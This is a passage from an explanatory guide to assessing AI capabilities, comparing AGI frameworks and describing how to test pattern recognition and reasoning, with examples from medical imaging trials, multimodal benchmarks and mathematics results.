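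In August 2026 the project's website still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Their scores show how quickly profiles can change, since on-the-spot reasoning went from 0 to 7 in about two years. They can't be used to judge a 2026 model, which would need new tests.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind's framework divides cognition into ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues treat eight as building blocks:

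- Perception: taking in and processing information from the surroundings.
- Generation: producing text, speech or actions.
- Attention: focusing on what matters.
- Learning: acquiring new knowledge and skills.
- Memory: storing and retrieving information over time.
- Reasoning: drawing valid conclusions.
- Metacognition: knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.
- Executive functions: setting goals, planning, resisting habitual responses and switching between tasks.

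The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. To solve a practical problem, for example, a system has to perceive it correctly, remember relevant facts, plan a series of steps and carry them out.

The protocol first tests the system on many tasks. Each faculty needs tasks that isolate it as far as possible, so that evaluators can tell which faculty caused a failure. The tasks should be private, to prevent contamination, and an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results. They should range from easy to very hard for people, because AI systems sometimes fail at tasks people find easy. They should also vary in format, because a system that does well only on multiple-choice questions may have learned to exploit that format without having the faculty being tested.

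Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, including the same examples and answer format. Burnell and colleagues want the sample to be demographically representative so that it captures the range of human ability. They limit it to adults with at least a high school education or the equivalent, because real-world tasks often require skills that people develop fully only in adulthood and through schooling.

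The last stage finds the system's percentile among the human results for each faculty. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that is below the median in any faculty to struggle with at least some real-world work. A system above the median in all ten would probably do well in many settings. One at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anybody in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. They avoid requiring a system to beat the best participant because the top score in a sample is hard to estimate reliably.

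These percentiles differ from those in Levels of AGI, which compares systems with skilled adults. Most adults cannot program, so a mediocre coding system might outperform 90% of a representative sample of adults and still be worse than the typical programmer. An assessor who reports a percentile therefore has to state which group the system was compared with.

The protocol also calls for an estimate of uncertainty. A small or repetitive set of tasks gives weak evidence about a faculty. A task may also test something other than what its designers intended, as when a memory test depends on reading tiny print. AI systems are also partly random, so the same system can get very different results when it repeats a task, especially a long one.

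So far the framework is only a plan. The profiles Burnell and colleagues published describe three hypothetical systems. Good tests are scarce for half of the faculties: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues announced a contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, to design tests for those five, with $200,000 in prizes.

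### Where the abilities fit among the three tiers

The table sorts all 29 abilities by tier, though some placements are debatable. Language, for example, is under pattern recognition because its basic operation in current systems is producing a likely continuation, but the higher levels of the OECD's language scale also involve reasoning. Generation appears twice because it covers both writing a sentence and operating a computer.

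| Tier | OECD scales | Abilities in the AGI score | Google DeepMind faculties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern recognition | Vision; language | Visual processing; auditory processing; reading and writing | Perception; generation of text and speech |
| Reasoning | Problem solving | On-the-spot reasoning; mathematics | Reasoning; problem solving |
| Agency | Manipulation; robotic intelligence | None | Executive functions; generation of actions |
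| No clear tier | Social interaction; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory | General knowledge; working memory; long-term memory storage; long-term memory retrieval; speed | Attention; learning; memory; metacognition; social cognition |

These profiles give little coverage to agency. The AGI score doesn't rate it as a separate ability. It gives only 1 point to planning and 1 to adaptation, both within on-the-spot reasoning, so a system could lose both and still score 98%. The OECD's agency scales are about robots, so an agent that books appointments or writes software has no scale of its own. Google DeepMind's executive functions are the closest match, but they are among the faculties that lack good tests. Assessors will need to test the agency tier directly with long tasks, whichever scheme they choose.

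Fourteen of the 29 abilities have no clear tier. Memory is the most important of these because both reasoning and agency depend on it. If the hospital's agent books a second scan and later forgets why, the result looks like a failure of agency, but the same agent might handle the follow-up perfectly if the whole task fitted into one session. An assessor can check whether memory is the problem by giving the agent the missing fact and seeing whether it finishes the job.

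Metacognition affects how far people can rely on a system's other abilities. Two systems that read medical scans may both be right 90% of the time, but one gives low confidence scores to most of its mistakes, while the other gives every answer the same score. Radiologists can recheck the first system's low-confidence cases, but they would have to recheck every scan the second one reads. A test that counts only correct labels would rate the two systems equally.

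A patient who misses an appointment may have forgotten it or may be frightened of the result, and the agent should respond differently in each case. Telling these cases apart takes social cognition, which the OECD and Google DeepMind rate separately. Hendrycks and colleagues split it among other abilities. They put understanding people's feelings under common sense, reading facial expressions under vision, and theory of mind under reasoning, so no entry in their profile would reveal a general weakness with people. For a job that involves patients or customers, an assessor using their scheme should collect the relevant parts and report them together.

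### Do human categories suit machines?

All three schemes start from categories of human ability, and there are good reasons to doubt that these categories fit machines. Factor analysis groups tests by how results vary from person to person, and the results of AI systems may vary in other ways. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction and zero for adaptation, which are both part of on-the-spot reasoning, so its overall score in that category is a poor guide to how it would do on any one test within it. AI systems also have abilities that people lack. A language model takes in text directly as data, without seeing or hearing it, and some systems perceive their surroundings with lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

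Burnell and colleagues concede much of this. They think it likely that some aspects of human cognition are irrelevant to machines and that machines will develop abilities outside the ten faculties. They defend the framework as a practical starting point that researchers can extend, and as one that rates what a system accomplishes, whatever mechanism it uses. For example, they suggest that an AGI should understand a passage of text at least as well as a person who reads it, even though the person must also recognise the letters.

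Hendrycks and colleagues argue that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, so any definition of it has to start with them. They also argue that the workarounds for missing abilities make AI look more general than it is, and may lead people to think that intelligence is too uneven to study systematically. The OECD gives a more practical reason to start with human abilities. They change little over time, so a scale based on them can stay the same while AI improves, whereas a benchmark may become obsolete within a year or two. The OECD may later add abilities beyond human ones. Its creativity experts already suspect that machine creativity will need different dimensions.

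The disagreement affects how each group tests memory. Burnell and colleagues don't divide memory into short-term and long-term stores, because those are mechanisms of the human brain. They assess only how well a system keeps track of information over time. Hendrycks and colleagues keep a similar division, which produces their most striking score of zero. Suppose the hospital's agent saves notes to a file and reads them before each step. Google DeepMind's protocol tests the whole system with its built-in tools, so the agent would get credit for remembering whatever it could retrieve from the file. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call the file another contortion. Google DeepMind's approach is more useful to the hospital, which needs to know whether the agent will remember the patient. The objection matters more for a claim about AGI, because a method that works for one patient's notes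 may fail over months of varied work.

Categories of human ability are reasonable for comparing AI with people, but there is less support for using them to predict how a system will do in a particular job. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long tasks, and one that understands people badly to struggle with complicated social situations, but they say researchers have yet to demonstrate such links. A later section covers a different approach, which rates how much of each ability a task demands.

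### Judgement, test batteries and percentiles

Expert judgement can cover abilities that nobody knows how to test. This let the OECD include creativity and robotic intelligence, and readers who have never seen a benchmark can understand its descriptions. But judgement is slow, and outsiders cannot easily repeat it. Reporting a single number also makes the experts' conclusions look more settled than they are. For example, the OECD's overview table lists metacognition at level 2, while its detailed chapter puts GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at levels 2 to 3.

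A battery of tests is faster and gives outsiders something to check. A sceptic who doubts GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage can tell it an address in the morning and ask for it in the afternoon. The comparison with people is the weak point. An AGI score of 100% stands for a highly proficient adult, but that standard comes from the design of the tasks. Burnell and colleagues cite the scheme as one of several that lack robust comparisons with human performance.

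Percentiles provide that comparison, but they are expensive because hundreds of people may have to take the same tests as the system. They can also exaggerate small differences. Suppose that almost all adults correctly answer between 95% and 98% of a set of easy questions. A system that answers 94% correctly would rank near the bottom of the sample, although it scored only a few points lower than most people. Percentiles also give the same result to every system that beats the whole sample. Assessors can manage both distortions by publishing the raw scores beside the percentiles.

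For assessing a particular system at the end of 2026, the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues are the most usable of the three because they already exist and apply to one system at a time. An assessor can run them on the current version, report the parts of each score, and add separate tests of agency and metacognition. A full human sample is rarely affordable, but a smaller one, tested under the conditions that Burnell and colleagues describe, is worth the cost for the abilities that matter most to the decision. The OECD's scales are better for assessing robots, or for explaining results to people who need to know what a system can do and can't use a test score. An assessor who uses these scales should rate the system afresh against the level descriptions and leave out the 2024 ratings.

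## Testing pattern recognition

A test of pattern recognition compares a system's labels with labels that people have good reason to trust. For the hospital's scan reader, radiologists first mark the lesions in several thousand scans. The developer trains the system on most of these scans and holds out the rest for the test, because a system can memorise the scans it learned from and then fail on new ones. (The section on reasoning covers the same problem in public benchmarks, where it is called contamination.) All the scans from one patient should also go in the same set, or the system may do well by recognising the patient.

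The test can be no more accurate than its labels. If the radiologist who labelled a scan overlooked a small tumour, a system that finds it is marked wrong. Biopsies and later scans give more reliable labels, but they take time.

### What a positive result means

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system clears. A patient with a positive result wants to know how likely they are to have the condition. None of these measures gives that probability, because it also depends on how common the condition is.

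Suppose a system detects breast cancer on mammograms with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98.5%. The table shows its results for 10,000 women in a screening programme, 80 of whom have cancer, and 10,000 women at a clinic for suspicious lumps, 2,000 of whom have cancer.

| | Screening programme | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer, flagged (true positives) | 64 | 1,600 |
| Women with cancer, missed (false negatives) | 16 | 400 |
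| Women without cancer, flagged (false positives) | 149 | 120 |
| Women without cancer, cleared (true negatives) | 9,771 | 7,880 |
| Chance that a flagged woman has cancer | 64 of 213, or 30% | 1,600 of 1,720, or 93% |

The system is equally good in both places, but most of its alarms in the screening programme are false because so many more of the women there are healthy. Accuracy is especially misleading for rare conditions. The system is right about 98.4% of the women in the screening programme, but a program that always answered "no cancer" would be right about 99.2% of them without ever finding a tumour.

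Most recognition systems produce a score, and someone must choose the cut-off above which it counts as positive. Lowering the cut-off catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. A developer can therefore reach any sensitivity by giving up specificity, so an assessor should never accept one figure without the other. To compare systems before choosing a cut-off, researchers often use the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a random person with the condition gets a higher score than a random person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

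### When the images change

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was the standard test of image recognition in the 2010s. In its best-known contest, a system had five guesses to place each photograph in one of 1,000 categories. In 2015 a Microsoft team reported an error rate of 4.94%, just below the human baseline of 5.1%, which came from one person who had studied the categories in preparation.

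The classifiers were less capable than their scores suggested. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as possible, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Another team made ObjectNet the same year by asking people to photograph household objects at odd angles, such as a chair lying on its back, and in unexpected rooms. Accuracy on ObjectNet was 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet, whose photographs mostly show things upright and in their usual places.

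Distribution shift is a change between the data a system was trained on and the data it is later used on. A held-out set cannot show how well a system performs after such a change, because the held-out images come from the same source as the training images. Poor performance under distribution shift is the main reason the OECD's experts rated vision at level 3.

Shortcut learning is one reason a shift can do so much damage. A system learns a shortcut when it relies on something that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with it. For example, in a 2018 study, Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. About a third of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the others. Networks could also identify almost perfectly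 which institution an X-ray came from, helped by details such as the metal markers that staff place beside the patient to show left and right. Recognising the institution therefore helped to predict pneumonia, and ranking the X-rays by institution alone gave an AUC of 0.86.

The network's AUC was 0.93 on held-out X-rays from the same two institutions but 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana University, where the shortcut did not help. The held-out set did not reveal the problem because it contained the same markers and the same difference in pneumonia rates. An assessor can look for shortcuts by testing on images from a hospital that supplied no training data, or by covering the lungs and checking whether the system still gives confident diagnoses.

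### The Swedish mammography trial

A trial can test a recognition system on the patients it is meant for. Sweden invites women to breast screening every 18 months to two years, and two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main results of a trial that compared this standard double reading with AI-supported reading.

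The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. After 19 exclusions, the AI group had 53,043 women and the control group had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the AI group, software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. Radiologists still made the decisions, so the trial tested radiologists using the software, and its results do not apply to the software by itself.

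| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The detection rates come from an earlier analysis of the trial, summarised in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. That analysis also found that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The extra detection did not bring more false positives. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Radiologists called back 2.2% of the AI group for further tests and 2.0% of the control group.

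The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The rate was 12% lower with AI (roughly 82 women against 93), but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to consider AI no worse than standard practice if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. They could, so the trial showed that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse on this outcome, but it did not show that AI prevents interval cancers.

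The higher sensitivity was statistically significant, but it does not by itself show that the women benefited. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it would also rise if AI helped radiologists find more tumours that would never have caused harm. The European panel considers this unlikely because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The interval cancers also support this view, since 75 were invasive in the AI group and 89 in the control group, though Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as a description. Fewer interval cancers in a larger trial would be stronger evidence.

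Even with these uncertainties, a trial like this is much stronger evidence than a benchmark. Women were randomly assigned to AI-supported reading or the comparison group, so the groups were alike in age, health and everything else that matters, apart from random differences whose likely size statisticians can calculate. The women had cancer at the rate normally found in screening, whereas test collections often contain many more cancers. The trial's results also reflected how radiologists responded to the software, which a test of the software alone cannot measure. A radiologist may trust a wrong mark or ignore a right one. The researchers also waited to see who developed cancer, so they could count tumours that both the software and the radiologists had missed.

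The trial took so long that a newer version of the software was available by the time the results arrived, more than three years after the last woman joined. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions on past mammograms. The newer one gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%. The newer version was better at flagging cancers that radiologists already found, but not those they missed. A hospital can use such a comparison, which costs much less than a new trial, to decide whether a trial's results still apply after an update.

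### What multimodal models still misread

The hospital could also show its scans to a multimodal model, a language model that takes in images as well as text. These models have improved so quickly that many published lists of their weaknesses are out of date. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and five other models on 55 benchmarks. Astra matched people at reading text in images (98.1 against 98.0) and at judging spatial relations in two dimensions (96.0 against 95.8). The table shows some of the gaps that remained in September 2026. Astra had the highest score of the six models in every row. The scoring methods differ, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

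| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 82.7 | 94.0 (people) |
| Finding a described object in a 3D scene | 73.8 | 95.0 (people) |
| Outlining objects throughout a video | 84.5 | 91.0 (specialised model) |
| Locating findings on 2D medical images | 61.5 | 81.8 (specialised model) |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 (people) |

Astra scores far lower on a harder counting test. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used only questions that three people had each answered correctly, then removed those that models could already solve. Astra answered just 27.5% of the remaining counting questions, even with three attempts at each. One image contained 106 rings of the same colour, and Astra's three answers were 56, 78 and 121. Because of the filtering, 27.5% is a poor guide to how often Astra miscounts in ordinary use, and 82.7 is a better one. The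 harder test is useful for identifying the kinds of image that cause trouble.

When a model miscounts objects, it has often recognized each one correctly. *Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (2026) cropped single shapes out of pictures in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to count them, and found that misread or overlooked shapes did not explain most of its errors. The model seems to have trouble keeping track of what it has already counted. This fits Rasheed and colleagues' finding that tools improve counting when the system first points to each object and then counts the points. Their finding is another reason to test a model with the tools it will have in use.

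A human-level average can also hide a specific weakness. Su and colleagues showed four models a speech bubble containing the misspelt word "cirto". On every attempt, all four read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", giving the word that belonged there instead of the one on the page. This error hardly matters when summarising a comic, but it could be serious when checking pharmacy labels, because two drugs may have almost the same name.

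The gap between AI models and people at reading clocks has shrunk quickly. ClockBench tests this skill with 180 clock faces, and its full set of images is private. When it launched in September 2025, the best model read 13.3% of the clocks correctly and people read 89.1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. A year later, Illingworth (2026), in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, reported 66.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 90.7% for people.

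Models read clocks more accurately when they show familiar times. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that many models tended to answer "10:10" whatever the clock showed, probably because advertisers often photograph clocks and watches set to that time. Newer models have a milder version of the problem. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) had an image generator draw clocks at set times and asked other systems to read them. GPT-5.6's reading matched the intended time for 71.8% of clocks set to quarter-hours, but for 50.7% of those set to less common times such as 7:23. Claude Opus 5 fell from 63.1% to 46.7%. A small program built only to read clocks scored about 78% on both, so bad drawing cannot explain the drop.

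Spatial judgement is still weaker in three dimensions than in two. On PerceptionBench, a test of basic visual skills, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 55.5% of questions about depth correctly, according to *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026). Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether four AI products could tell which way the symbols on an eye chart were facing. Switching from the fast mode to the thinking mode raised Grok's accuracy from 64.1% to 96.6% but lowered GPT's from 97.0% to 93.3%, so a result is incomplete if it doesn't state the mode.

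To follow objects through a video, a system has to outline each one in every frame and tell them apart when they come close together. Astra is now within a few points of the specialised model, although it still has trouble with small parts and exact edges. The other five general models are still far behind, with scores between 32.0 and 57.9.

The medical results are the most important for the hospital. Astra scored 86.0 on questions about medical images, higher than the earlier model that Rasheed and colleagues used for comparison. On pathology slides, it could often find cell nuclei but could not reliably identify their type. A model can thus have broad medical knowledge and reason well about a case but fail to recognize the visual patterns that the diagnosis depends on. Good answers to medical questions therefore can't replace a test on the kind of images the hospital uses.

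More recent models are still uneven. On *MarrBench* (2026), a set of classic vision tasks, Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.2 out of 100 and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 60.2, but the margins of error are so wide that the order could be due to chance. The differences on single tasks were much larger. On a picture of a faulty circuit board, Gemini marked both defects, while Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol missed one. A factory choosing an inspection system would learn more from testing the options on fifty pictures of its own boards than from the overall ranking.

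### A checklist for recognition tests

After a recognition system scores well on a held-out set, an assessor should make four further checks before relying on it.

1. Change the conditions. Test on images from a site, a camera and a period that supplied no training data, and report the result for each separately. For the scan reader, this means another hospital's scanners and patients. Repeat the test after every software update.

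2. Collect rare cases on purpose. A random sample of 1,000 scans may contain only ten examples of an unusual tumour, and ten are too few. A system that misses a quarter of such tumours would still catch all ten about once in every 18 tests. Report sensitivity for rare cases separately, because they barely affect the average.

3. Check confidence and consistency. Among the answers to which a system assigns 90% confidence, about 90% should be right. Then run each case several times. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images, found that the best model answered correctly on all three attempts for 103 of 161 tasks. Su and colleagues, by contrast, counted a question as solved if any of three attempts was right. The choice makes a big difference. A system with an independent 80% chance of success on each attempt would score 99% by the lenient rule and 51% by the strict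 one. The strict rule suits a hospital better, since nobody there will know which attempt to believe.

4. Compare the system with people in use. Test the staff who do the job now, both with the system and without it. Where mistakes are costly and there are enough cases, assign cases to the two ways of working at random, and follow them long enough to find out what both missed.

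## Testing reasoning

A right answer to a reasoning question may come from memory. If a hospital tests a diagnostic system on a difficult case from a medical journal, for example, the system's training data may have included the article, which gives the diagnosis.

Such contamination is hard to avoid because language models learn from a large part of the public internet, where people post benchmark questions and discuss the solutions. Outsiders usually cannot search the training data, so they have to design tests that a model cannot pass by recalling answers.

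### Four ways to tell reasoning from recall

The most direct way to test reasoning is to write new problems and keep them private. A group of mathematicians does this for a test called First Proof. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model solved six or seven of the ten research-level problems in the second batch, in June 2026. A hospital could test a model on cases from last month, after the model's training ended.

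A model can score much lower on new problems than on ones it may have seen in training. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. In either case, the 100% score is a poor guide to how Astra would do on a new flaw.

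Testers can also alter a well-known problem so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. In an old riddle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. The boat has room for only one of them at a time, and the farmer can't leave the wolf with the goat or the goat with the cabbage. The usual solution takes seven crossings. If the tester changes the boat to hold everything, one crossing is enough, and a system that still lists seven is reciting the usual solution. In the lung lesion example, the tester could remove the older scan, which should make the system less certain of its diagnosis.

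Another option is a puzzle that can be made larger without changing its rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold discs temporarily. The player moves one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs take 7 and ten take 1,023. A system that has only memorised solutions for short stacks should fail on any taller stack, whereas one that can apply the rules should solve taller stacks unless it makes a mistake.

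Finally, testers can ask an AI system to prove something nobody has proved before. Since no proof exists yet, the system cannot answer from memory. Testers can check the proof with a proof assistant such as Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so exactly that a small program can check every step. The method works for mathematics and for some questions about software, but no program can check a diagnosis this way.

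### The dispute over reasoning and pattern matching

Apple researchers used altered problems and puzzles of increasing size to argue that language models match patterns instead of reasoning. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school word problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

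Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant remarks to the problems. In one problem, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. Remarks like this lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

Changing names and numbers gave only weak evidence against the best models, whose scores fell very little. Some of the variation is also luck. A model with a 90% chance of solving each problem would typically score about 3 points above or below 90 on a set of 100. The kiwi result is harder to dismiss, although school problems rarely include irrelevant facts, and a pupil might also assume that the five small kiwis mattered.

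The dispute became much louder in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles:

- Checker jumping: swap two rows of coloured pieces by sliding and jumping.
- River crossing: take pairs of people across a river in a small boat without leaving anyone in forbidden company.
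- Blocks world: rearrange stacks of blocks into a target arrangement.

A simulator checked every move, so the researchers could see where a solution first went wrong. On the easiest puzzles, models without a chain of thought did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, both kinds of model failed every time. Reasoning models also wrote less as the puzzles approached that size, though they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

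One comparison in the paper suggested that Claude was recalling solutions from its training data. It could make about 100 correct moves in a row in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four moves in a river crossing puzzle that needed only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the web has many worked solutions to the Tower of Hanoi and few to larger river crossings.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written with the model Claude Opus. Lawsen pointed out that river crossings with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, so the test had marked models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. Lawsen also blamed output limits. A solution for 15 discs has 32,767 moves, which even at two tokens per move would exceed Claude's output limit of 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text, such as words or parts of words). When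 Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the moves, they wrote correct ones.

The complaint about impossible puzzles was right. The programs are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model could recall the standard Tower of Hanoi program from textbooks. Output limits don't explain the errors on smaller stacks, since the 255 moves for eight discs easily fit within them. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the objections about impossible puzzles and output limits in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When given only solvable river crossings, reasoning models could handle more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still made errors at around eight discs, even when they could work in smaller stages.

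Small errors that accumulate over many moves can help explain the sudden collapse. If a system gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete all 1,023 moves for ten discs in about 36% of attempts. At 99% per move, it will almost never finish. A test that accepts only perfect solutions can therefore make a small error rate look like a complete inability to reason. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues reduced errors at each step by asking a model for one move at a time and taking a vote among several answers. Their system solved a tower of 20 discs, making more than a million moves without a mistake.

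Later models also do much better without such help. GSM1k is a set of new school problems in the style of GSM8K, written to detect memorisation. GPT-6 Astra solved 97% of them without writing out any steps. On the Tower of London, a puzzle related to the Tower of Hanoi, it was right 70% of the time under the same restriction, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5. The Apple papers' test designs remain useful, but their results describe models that are now far behind. The papers also treat "reasoning" and "pattern matching" as mutually exclusive, but a model can use learned patterns to choose each step and still reach a conclusion that depends on all the steps.

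### What the main benchmarks test

The table gives the results that OpenAI published for four reasoning benchmarks when it launched Astra in September 2026.

| Benchmark | What the system has to do | Astra | Best other model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems with answers a computer can check | 97.6% | 87.8% (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) |
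| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert questions from dozens of subjects | 57.2% | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Work out the rule of a grid puzzle from a few examples | 98.5% | 98.5% (Claude Fable 5) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Do the same with several interacting rules | 95.0% | 92.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

FrontierMath is made by the research institute Epoch AI, which requires every problem to be new and unpublished. Its hardest part, Tier 4, has 43 problems, 41 of them private. Astra's score corresponds to 40 of those 41. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model can run calculations in Python and use up to a million tokens before it submits an answer, usually a number or formula. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for the argument behind it. A model could therefore calculate a few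 small cases, find a pattern and submit the right answer without being able to prove it.

OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, so those problems are less private for OpenAI's models than for others. However, that access cannot explain the high scores of Anthropic's models. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 135 of FrontierMath's 350 problems and removed another 12, so assessors should not compare scores from before and after that date.

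Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge as much as reasoning, so a wrong answer may mean only that the model lacks an obscure fact. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions, and the organisers rejected any that leading AI models could already answer, according to the University of Sydney (2026). This filter is one reason GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 scored only 2.7% and 8% in early tests. Scale AI, one of the organisers, describes two rounds of expert review and a later search for questions whose answers were easy to find online. That left 2,500 public questions and a private set of similar difficulty.

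Web access creates another problem, because search engines have indexed copies of the exam. Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* therefore marks the systems whose developers mention some filtering of search results. It lists a score of 64.7% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, almost the same as the best score in OpenAI's comparison five months later. This may be because the remaining questions are exceptionally hard or because some of the official answers are wrong, but the scores alone don't show which.

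The ARC-AGI puzzles need almost no specialist knowledge. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair the second grid might be the first with its largest shape recoloured, for example, and the solver has to infer this rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-1 was the abstract reasoning test on which o3 made its breakthrough at the end of 2024. ARC-AGI-2 is harder because a puzzle may combine several rules or make one rule depend on another. (ARC-AGI-3 is an interactive test and belongs with agency. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on it depending on the harness, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes.)

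FrontierMath Tier 4 and both of these ARC-AGI tests are close to saturation, the point at which the best systems score too high for a benchmark to distinguish them. An assessor can still use them to rule out weak systems, but needs harder problems, or problems from the job the system would do, to choose between strong ones.

### A theorem that no model could have memorised

In October 2026 OpenAI released papers, written by one of its models, on 372 open problems in mathematics. One result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs for which its value is zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The important zeros lie in a vertical strip of the plane, with horizontal positions between 0 and 1. The model proved that none lies to the right of 7/8. Because the zeros are symmetrical, none lies to the left of 1/8 either, so the proof excludes a quarter of the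 strip. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a thin region along each edge that narrows with height.

The paper is 199 pages long, but nobody has to check it all by eye. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, describe a version in Lean. Verification of this kind works as follows:

1. The author, human or machine, translates the theorem and the whole argument into Lean.
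2. Lean checks that each step follows from the basic rules of mathematics or from something already proved. If there is a gap, the check fails.
3. A mathematician reads the statement of the theorem to make sure it means what it should, since Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Here the statement is only nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's public library, which leaves little room for a trick.
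4. Somebody else runs the check again. For the zeta theorem, a second run has confirmed the result.

The model could not have recalled a proof of this theorem, because none existed, but it may have remembered many of the ideas used in the proof. Adamczewski and Bloom, in a paper discussed below, cite the mathematician Terence Tao's description of contamination as a spectrum. At one end a model reproduces a published solution, and toward the other it combines known techniques in a way that can be legitimate research. The zeta paper develops a new sieve, a tool for studying primes, and makes two existing methods work together. Human mathematicians also build on known methods, and combining them in a long argument where each step depends on earlier ones is reasoning by any ordinary definition.

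A famous success is weak evidence of how often a system succeeds. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, some of them only partial. About 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs by 10 October, and OpenAI had withdrawn three other proofs. The standard procedure used about three hours of computing per result, but the zeta theorem did not come from that procedure, so it probably took much more.

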